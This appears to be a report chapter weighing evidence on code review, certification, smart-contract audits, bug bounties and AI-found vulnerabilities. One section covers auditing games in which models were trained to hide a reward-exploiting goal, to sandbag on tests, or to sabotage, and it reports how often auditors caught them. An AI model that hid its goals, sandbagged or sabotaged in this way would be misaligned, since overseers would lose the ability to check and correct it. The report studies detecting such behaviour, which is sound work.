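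The developers' results varied widely, but neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. With only 30 people, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation, so experience may still help somewhat. But a client would probably learn more by giving candidates a short test with planted flaws than by reading their CVs. The developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a client who rewards long lists of findings will have to spend time checking them.

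Instructions about what to look for seem to matter much more. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 volunteers, most of them professional software engineers, to review 160 lines of code containing two flaws. The code wrote users' personal details into an error log and protected passwords with an outdated algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer one of four sets of instructions.

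| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the leak of personal details | Found the outdated algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a seven-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

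Telling reviewers to focus on security raised the detection rate for the two flaws combined from 12% to 54%, a very large effect for one sentence of instruction. That is an increase of about four and a half times. The paper's headline claim that these reviewers were eight times more likely to find a flaw is based on a ratio of odds. The checklists added no statistically significant improvement, even though both checklists contained items pointing to the two flaws.

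Many volunteers who received no security instructions said they had concentrated on other things, such as the structure of the code. A few thought security was somebody else's job. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Instructions can correct that kind of assumption but can't supply missing knowledge. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, 60 participants could not find a flaw even after the researchers warned them it was there.

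The effect may differ in size in other reviews. Both flaws were well known, and a specialist in security would presumably look for such flaws without being asked. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

### Adding more reviewers

If each of k independent reviewers has a chance p of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

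1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For the leak of personal details, p was about 3% without security instructions and 46% with them. According to the formula, ten reviewers without the instructions would find the leak only 26% of the time, and it would take about 20 to match one reviewer with them. Two reviewers with the instructions would find it 71% of the time, and five would find it 96% of the time. These numbers are very uncertain, because the 3% comes from only one of 33 reviewers finding the leak. Still, a client should probably improve the instructions before paying for more people.

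The formula applies to one flaw at a time. Using an average p across flaws makes a review look more thorough than it is, because extra reviewers mostly rediscover the easy flaws. Without security instructions, the average detection rate for the two flaws was 12%, which implies that ten reviewers would find 73% of such flaws. Calculated separately, the chance that at least one of the ten finds the flaw is 26% for the leak and 91% for the outdated algorithm, an average of 59%.

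A more serious problem arises when reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose that each reviewer at half of all security firms has a 40% chance of finding a certain flaw, while training at the other firms leads everyone there to overlook it. A randomly chosen reviewer then has a 20% chance of finding it, and the formula gives ten reviewers an 89% chance. That is correct if each comes from a different, randomly chosen firm. But if a client hires all ten from one randomly chosen firm, the chance is only about 50%, and hiring a hundred from that firm would barely raise it, because half the time the firm is one where everyone overlooks the flaw.

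Assuming that reviewers miss flaws independently of one another is the same mistake as assuming that separately written programs fail independently. A shared blind spot may also explain why the cryptographic scheme SIKE went unbroken for so long.

### Finding planted flaws in AI models

In an auditing game, one team trains an AI model to have a hidden flaw, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues described an influential example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from an automatic grader like those used in AI training, even by exploiting the grader's mistakes, and to conceal this goal.

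Four teams investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. Their methods included studying the model's internal activity, provoking unusual behaviour and searching the data. The fourth team could only send messages and read the replies, and it did not find the goal. The result suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to be sure. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance it would be this one.

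People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes AI agents that can replay it many times from the same starting point. An agent working alone found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and often stuck with an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

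Just four independent attempts would include a success about 43% of the time, according to the coverage formula. The agents therefore probably shared blind spots, or the pooling step discarded some correct answers. The researchers had also developed the agent on the same game, so it might do worse on a new one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set human reviewers the harder problem of detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Sandbagging could make a dangerous model look harmless. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic took part in the game. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the reviewers.

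The team of three or four reviewers first spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and measuring internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missing one of the two real ones. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, which raised their score to two out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

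After further training on a single correct answer from the relevant test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some harmless models improved too, so the reviewers still couldn't tell which models had been sandbagging. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it sandbagged. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that sandbag for their own reasons might be harder to correct than models that researchers trained to sandbag.

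A game at Anthropic had a much better result, probably because the models did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher had two hours to judge five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. He used about 2,100 records of conversations an AI agent had with each model. He classified all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve once in 32 games.

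The AI agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they were lost among thousands of others when it combined the results. The researcher found them by reading the conversations that scored highest for concerning behaviour. Average scores can hide a serious fault here, just as they can hide one uncontrolled hazard in a safety case.

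This game is weak evidence about a model that conceals its intentions. Anthropic was also testing its own audit, and the auditor plays a similar role in its real audits. However, the two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released products, which made the saboteurs harder to identify.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this type in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of one AI model, covering 14 hidden behaviours, from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests. They then ran an AI auditor 16 times on each model with each of several tools. A run succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

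| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text completion operated by the auditor | About 35% |
| Chat, plus raw text completion with prompts from another AI model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

In raw text completion, the model continues text outside the usual chat format, which sometimes reveals things it has learned to hide in conversation. This tool helped only when a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for it. When auditors had to operate it themselves, they did not use it at all in two-thirds of the runs. As with the code-review checklists, reviewers gained little from having help available.

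The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models, but made results slightly worse on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. The tool meant to make models honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these. In other cases the auditor had the right evidence but did not understand it. For example, when a model was cheating on programming tests, a white-box tool pointed to programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

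The best tool also depended on the flaw. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But one black-box tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The users it wrote mentioned Anthropic, and the auditor used this clue to find the flaw in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

These results may apply only to the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A more capable auditor might make better use of white-box tools. The researchers also created each flaw through narrow extra training, and such flaws may leave clearer traces than those that develop by accident.

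### Whether reviewers need to see inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that reviewers need much more than the ability to send messages to a model. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. With white-box access, which includes the model's internals, reviewers can use gradients to search for failures and can train the model further to look for hidden abilities.

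Casper and colleagues also want reviewers to have "outside-the-box" access to the developer's training data, source code, documents and internal test results, which can show them where to look. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, because testing the actual system gives concrete evidence of how it behaves. Source code and documents alone can't provide this evidence, since they may describe a system that differs from the one in use. This position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

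The experiments only partly support giving reviewers more access. Training data helped expose the hidden goal in the 2025 game, and both Anthropic's agents and the human teams benefited from it. Taylor and colleagues' reviewers were allowed to train the models, which gave them their most useful method. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that white-box tools could distract an auditor. The experiments measure what reviewers manage to do in a limited time, which can be less than the extra access allows in principle.

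The term "black-box" also covers very different kinds of access. The best tools in *AuditBench* did not require access to the model's internal activity, but they did require changing the format of its input, which an ordinary chat website does not allow. A company that let reviewers do this could improve its audits considerably without showing them the weights.

Another study in the Berkeley thesis compared nine implementations of the same web application and concluded that code review and black-box testing complement each other. A client with a fixed budget may therefore do better to buy some of each.

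Developers limit access mainly because a leak could give competitors their trade secrets and because criminals could remove the safeguards from stolen models. Google also told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

Developers can reduce the risk of leaks. Reviewers could run white-box analyses through a controlled connection that keeps the weights on the company's computers, though building one that is both flexible and secure remains difficult. They could also work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, already examines nuclear sites in person. Contracts and penalties could discourage leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest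 that a company's employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

### What nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have repeated the Gujarat trial with security reviewers. Researchers could give many reviewers the same product with planted flaws, and randomly assign each reviewer to be chosen and paid by either the maker or a central fund. This would show whether independence helps reviewers find more flaws or only makes them more willing to report the ones they find. The same design could test the effect of the right to publish, which AI companies and their evaluators have negotiated without experimental evidence.

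There is also little evidence on most kinds of outside-the-box access. Auditing games have tested whether access to training data helps reviewers, but apparently not whether internal test results or interviews with the developer's staff do. No one has shown that reviewers who are good at finding planted flaws are equally good at finding natural ones. Researchers could check this by giving reviewers old versions of products whose flaws later became public, provided that the reviewers did not already know about those flaws.

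Experiments with human experts are difficult mainly because they need so many people. Suppose wider access raises a team's chance of finding a hidden flaw from 50% to 80%. An experiment would need about 39 teams with each kind of access to have the usual 80% chance of detecting even this large improvement. The 2025 game had four teams altogether, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results.

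## Statistics on whether scrutinised systems fail less often

Experiments with planted flaws measure how many problems reviewers find, but buyers also want to know whether reviewed products fail less often in use. Researchers have studied this using the records of operating systems, browsers, certified products and programs that hold money on a blockchain. Two biases affect all of these records.

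### Attractive targets and busy searchers

Attackers prefer valuable targets, whose owners also buy more reviews. Suppose review halves the chance that an attack succeeds, but each reviewed system attracts four times as many attacks as an unreviewed one. Attackers will then succeed against reviewed systems about twice as often, even though review works.

The other bias is that closer scrutiny raises the number of reported flaws. If reviewers find and fix 15 of the 20 flaws in one program and 5 of the 100 in another, the first program has three times as many flaws on record, but only 5 left compared with 95. After the serious Heartbleed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL became public in 2014, its developers tripled their monthly rate of code changes, simplified the code, and had found and fixed 91 flaws by the end of 2016. These fixes added to OpenSSL's flaw count, which would have made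 the library look as if it was getting worse.

A fall in the number of flaws fixed may mean that the code has improved or that fewer people are working on it. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and smaller numbers for two web server programs, Apache and Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

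### OpenBSD's original code

Comparing a program with its own past avoids some of these problems, since its purpose and users change relatively little. Ozment and Schechter did this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) to find out whether code gets better or worse with age. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority.

The study started with version 2.3, released in May 1998, and collected every vulnerability reported over the next seven and a half years. It then traced each flaw back through old versions of the code to find when it first appeared. Of 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3. The original code still made up at least 61% of the system at the end of the study, so this does not mean it was unusually bad.

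People reported 58 of these original flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 600 times. But the improvement was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the original flaws, and the researchers estimated, using a statistical model, that about a third were still undiscovered at the end. That estimate is fairly uncertain, since only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data acceptably.

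The most likely alternative explanation for the drop in reported vulnerabilities is that people searched less. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that vulnerability reports do not record how many people looked, for how long or with what skill. If people searched harder in the later years, the figures understate the improvement.

OpenBSD may also be unusual. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found no convincing decline in the rate at which people discovered flaws in three of the four operating systems he studied. He could not rule out that the rate for a given program stays constant for years. Ozment and Schechter replied that his database did not reliably record when flaws first appeared. But XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no general rise or fall in security bugs across many projects, although individual projects had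 strong trends in both directions.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, with 1,630 flaws. In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines of code fell from release to release. It did not fall in newly written code, which suggests the gains came from repairing old code rather than from developers learning to make fewer mistakes.

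Part of this fall is probably an illusion, because researchers can count only the flaws that somebody has found. People had 20 years to find flaws in a release from 2000, but only a few months for one from 2020. Even if every release had the same number of flaws, the newest would appear to have the fewest. Shi and colleagues accept that this could affect the last few releases, but it could also affect earlier ones because many flaws last for years. The 2006 result is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares how often people reported flaws in the same code during two equal periods.

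### How long secret flaws last

Public reports leave out flaws that somebody has found and kept secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the American research organisation RAND, uses rare records of such flaws. A private group that the report calls BUSBY supplied details of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The flaws were zero-days, meaning that no public fix existed when the group found them.

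Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. These times exclude the years the flaw had been in the product before the group found it.

The researchers also estimated how often outsiders found and published the same flaws. Ablon explained in a talk, also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, that at the end of each year they counted how many flaws in the group's stockpile had become public, removed those, and continued with the rest. The median share that became public was 5.7% a year. When they checked every 90 days, the median was 0.87%, and when they treated all 14 years as one period, it was 40%.

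The 5.7% figure understates the chance that outsiders will also find a newly found flaw, because the stockpile included old flaws that outsiders had failed to find for years. It also counts only public discoveries. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry more about a hostile agency finding the same flaw and keeping it secret, which would not appear in these figures.

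Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, had seen shorter lifetimes. He told Motherboard, for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that the average was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Flaws that people trade may become public sooner than those a group finds and keeps, which could explain the difference. In the RAND data, the few exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Brown also said that patches, disclosures and zero-days had become much more common in about the previous five years.

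If publishing source code helps outsiders find flaws, secret flaws should survive for less time in open products than in closed ones. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant difference. But they had only 74 flaws in open code and 123 in closed code, and could use just 127 exploits in the survival analysis, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Their data also covered only flaws that earlier reviewers had missed, so it can't be used to estimate how many others reviewers had already removed from open code.

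### Old flaws found by AI models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the model it later used against HAWK and AES, had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* lists a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity*, on the blog brontosaurusrex (2026), reproduces Anthropic's statement that many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old and that the OpenBSD one was the oldest found so far.

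That flaw had therefore been in OpenBSD since about the time Ozment and Schechter's study began, and in two decades neither the developers nor outside readers had reported it. This fits the 2006 estimate that many old flaws remained. Even heavily repeated testing can miss a flaw. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line of code in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem.

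The ages of these flaws don't show that old code is worse than new code. Most of OpenBSD's code was old in 2005, so a search of the whole system would find mostly old flaws even if every line were equally likely to contain one. Announcements also tend to feature the oldest examples.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found and exploited a third old flaw, a 17-year-old vulnerability in the operating system FreeBSD, without human help. The blog flyingpenguin objected that FreeBSD had already published a fix on 26 March, in a notice crediting "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The blog attributed the discovery to an earlier model. The notice doesn't identify the model, but either way an AI model found a flaw that people had missed for 17 years.

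Outsiders cannot yet check many of the results. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that thousands of findings were still going through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder gives developers time to fix a flaw before publishing it. The published examples also differ in severity: the OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine, whereas the FreeBSD one let an attacker run code on it remotely. Two flaws are far too few to show that OpenBSD's more careful developers account for the difference.

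AI search could allow better comparisons, because researchers can measure the effort put into each search. Anthropic ran its model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw, according to a passage quoted by PC Gamer. Researchers could spend the same sum on a heavily reviewed program and on a similar one with little review, then compare the number of serious flaws per thousand lines. This would largely remove the bias that comes from searching some programs harder than others. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

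AI models may also be making RAND's overlap figures out of date. In a statement quoted on Hacker News, OpenAI says its security tool independently identified faulty code corresponding to four of six flaws that developers later fixed in dnsmasq, a widely used network program. OpenAI chose the example, and a sample of six is consistent with a true overlap anywhere from 22% to 96%. But if many people search with similar models, they will probably find the same flaws much more often than BUSBY and its rivals did, and a secret flaw would then be less likely to stay secret for 6.9 years.

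### Certified products

Experts broke three California voting systems that had already passed certification, but three systems are too few to show whether certification helps in general. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) studied all 5,356 current and expired certificates issued under Common Criteria, an international scheme for checking the security of products. A laboratory paid by the product's maker examines the product against a written specification. A higher "evaluation assurance level" requires more documents, more testing and a deeper search for weaknesses. Getting a certificate can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

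The researchers wrote software to match the certificates to a US government database of known vulnerabilities. They found 362 certified products with at least one. They left smartcards out of the main analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database.

Products with higher assurance levels had almost as many reported flaws as those with lower levels. The correlation was −0.02, where −1 would mean that a higher level always went with fewer flaws and 0 would mean no relationship. The flaws in higher-level products were somewhat milder, with a correlation of −0.28 between level and average severity, so assurance level accounts for about 8% of the variation in severity rankings. Some individual requirements had slightly stronger correlations with severity, such as stricter vulnerability assessment at −0.34. Most statisticians would call these relationships weak to moderate,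 though Janovsky and colleagues call them strong.

The lack of a link with the number of flaws may be partly due to poor data. The software could match only 684 certificates to any product name in the database, and the others counted as having no flaws, which would hide any real link. The severity result has a different weakness, because it can include only products with at least one known flaw.

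The comparison also covers only certified products. Products certified to a high level are often of a different kind from those certified to a low one, and they may be smaller or have fewer features in which a serious flaw could occur. This seems the most likely alternative explanation for the milder flaws.

Makers can also choose what the laboratory examines. One network camera was certified on the assumption that no attacker could connect to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection. In another case, three flaws were already public when the product was certified, and the maker took three more years to fix them.

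### Audits of smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and move money automatically. Developers often hire a security firm to audit the code before launch. Thefts are usually public and measured in dollars, so these programs should provide better data on the effects of review than most software does. Counting losses also avoids treating every flaw as equally harmful. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) cites an earlier study in which attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts that automatic tools flagged as vulnerable.

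Beyer, who works for an audit firm, examined 218 attacks on blockchain businesses between January 2022 and March 2026, with total losses of about $7.8 billion. At least 105 of the victims, or 48%, had received a public audit, and they accounted for about 55% of the money lost. Without the theft from the exchange Bybit, that share falls to about 45%.

Neither percentage shows whether audits work, because Beyer does not report how many businesses had audits and were never attacked. If 70% of all comparable businesses had been audited, the attack rate among audited businesses would have been about 40% of the rate among unaudited ones. If only 20% had been audited, it would have been nearly four times the unaudited rate.

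Stolen keys, deceived employees, compromised suppliers and manipulated votes caused about half of all losses, and a normal audit of a contract's code does not cover most of these. At Bybit, attackers tricked staff into approving a harmful change. An auditor had examined the contract but not the screen on which staff approved transactions.

Beyer says nine of the twelve largest losses at audited businesses fell outside the scope of a normal audit. His own list seems to support eight at most, because it includes an $80 million theft through reentrancy, which auditors routinely look for. In a reentrancy attack, the attacker calls a contract again before it has finished updating its records. In the other cases involving faulty code, Beyer says, the developers had changed the code after the audit, or the fault was in a part the auditors had not fully covered.

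The risk-rating firm Exponential found that projects without a published audit were 68% more likely to suffer a hack or similar event than projects with one, according to DL News. The firm apparently did not adjust for other differences between the projects. Careless or dishonest teams are probably less likely to pay for an audit, and their projects would fail more often anyway.

*Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* (Lyandres, 2024, since updated) covers more than 4,000 projects launched between 2020 and 2025. It found that whether a project bought an audit before launch was systematically related to its design. Audited and unaudited projects therefore differed from the start, so a difference in their failure rates need not be due to the audit. Audited projects may also have held more money and attracted more attackers, which could hide a real benefit of auditing.

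Project owners have reasons to buy an audit even if it does little for security. *Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Assurance* (2023) examined 483 audit reports on 272 projects and found that the price of a project's token rose by about 10%, relative to the market, in the two days around publication. Owners decide whether to publish, so good reports may be overrepresented. Still, a rise of this size would make an audit worthwhile as advertising, and it would also give attackers more to steal.

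### Browser bounties

In 2013 Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner compared the bug bounties for Google's Chrome browser and for Firefox. The two cost almost the same over three years, but Chrome's produced far more reports:

| | Chrome | Firefox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total paid | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Rewards | 501 | 190 |
| Average reward | About $1,160 | $3,000 |

Chrome's bug bounty programme accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in the browser's security notices. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers estimated that bounties were two to several hundred times more cost-effective than hiring experts. Even the low end of this very wide range suggests that bounties are a cheap way to find flaws. They are cheap partly because many people search without being paid.

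The difference between the browsers may come from the size of the prizes. Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, while Google paid from $500 to $10,000. The chance of a large reward may have attracted more people. But Chrome and Firefox had different code, and Google could accept minor reports that would not have earned $3,000 from Mozilla. Two programmes are too few to separate these explanations.

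The number and cost of the rewards do not show whether users were safer. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of the same two browsers, argues that a report's value depends partly on whether an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before the company's staff did. One report of a flaw that criminals were about to find may be worth more than a hundred reports of flaws that staff would have fixed the following week.

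Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox's bounty programme helps explain why its flaws disappeared faster than OpenBSD's. In the first nine years they studied for each program, the average flaw lasted 549 days in Firefox and 1,227 in OpenBSD. Firefox also had far more users, more developers and more frequent releases, any of which could explain the gap. It still had nearly ten times as many known flaws per line of code, although its popularity probably led more people to look for them.

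### Strength of the field evidence

The ratings below concern evidence that a practice makes systems safer in use, which is harder to show than that it finds flaws.

| Practice | Best available comparison | Result | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of review and repair | The same OpenBSD code in two successive periods | Reports of original flaws fell by about half | Moderate for OpenBSD, weak for software in general |
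| Publishing source code | Secret flaws in open and closed products | No significant difference in how long they lasted | Very weak, with a small and unusual sample |
| Certification to a higher level | Products certified to higher and lower levels | About as many flaws, but somewhat milder ones | Weak, since the products differ in kind |
| Auditing smart contracts | Projects with and without a published audit | Hacks and similar events 68% more likely without one | Weak, since careful teams may be likelier to buy audits |
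| Paying bounties | Chrome and Firefox, which both paid them | Hundreds of flaws found at low cost | Weak, with no similar browser that paid none |
| Searching with AI models | None yet | Decades-old flaws found in well-reviewed software | Too early to judge |
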